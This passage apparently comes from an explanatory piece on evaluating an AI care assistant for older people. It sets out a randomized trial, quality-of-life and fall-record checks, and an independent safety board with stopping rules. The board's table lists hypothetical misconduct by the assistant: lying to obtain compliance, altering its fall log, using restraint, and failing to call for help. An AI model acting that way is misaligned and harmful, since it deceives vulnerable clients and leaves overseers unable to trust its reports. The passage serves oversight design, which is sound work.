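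The trial then randomly assigns 800 people to six months of usual care, half with the assistant and half without it. Independent researchers measure quality of life with ASCOT and give both groups the same walking sensor. They also compare the assistant's fall log with ambulance and hospital records. An independent safety board, whose pay doesn't depend on the result, can stop the trial or the later deployment.

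| Result | What the board does |
|---|---|
| A confirmed case of restraint, a lie to obtain compliance or an altered log | Pauses the assistant in every home until the developer finds and corrects the cause |
| A failure to call for help over an urgent medicine or a detected fall | Does the same |
| Walking at least 10% lower than in the comparison group, even if falls are lower too | Stops deployment |
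| More than 10% of the falls in ambulance and hospital records missing from the log | Stops deployment |
| A loss of 0.05 or more in average quality of life that the trial can't rule out | Refuses wider deployment |

The last rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. If individual ASCOT scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the trial can estimate the average difference to within about 0.028. An assistant that made no difference to quality of life would have about a 94% chance of passing. The 0.05 limit is smaller than the 0.073 gap that Towers and colleagues found between better- and worse-rated homes.

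The trial is much too small to show whether the assistant prevents serious falls. If 5% of the comparison group had one, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, too large to reliably detect a real drop from 5% to 4%. The trial could also miss rare harms, since a kind of harm that affected none of the 400 clients could still have a true rate as high as about 0.75%. The board therefore continues random audits and independent interviews after deployment, and treats each major software update as a new version.

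Stopping the assistant could hurt people who have come to depend on it. A man with Parkinson's who relies on it for medication reminders will still need his levodopa the next morning. Before he joins the trial, the provider has to name someone who will remind him if the board switches the assistant off, and pay that person to be available.
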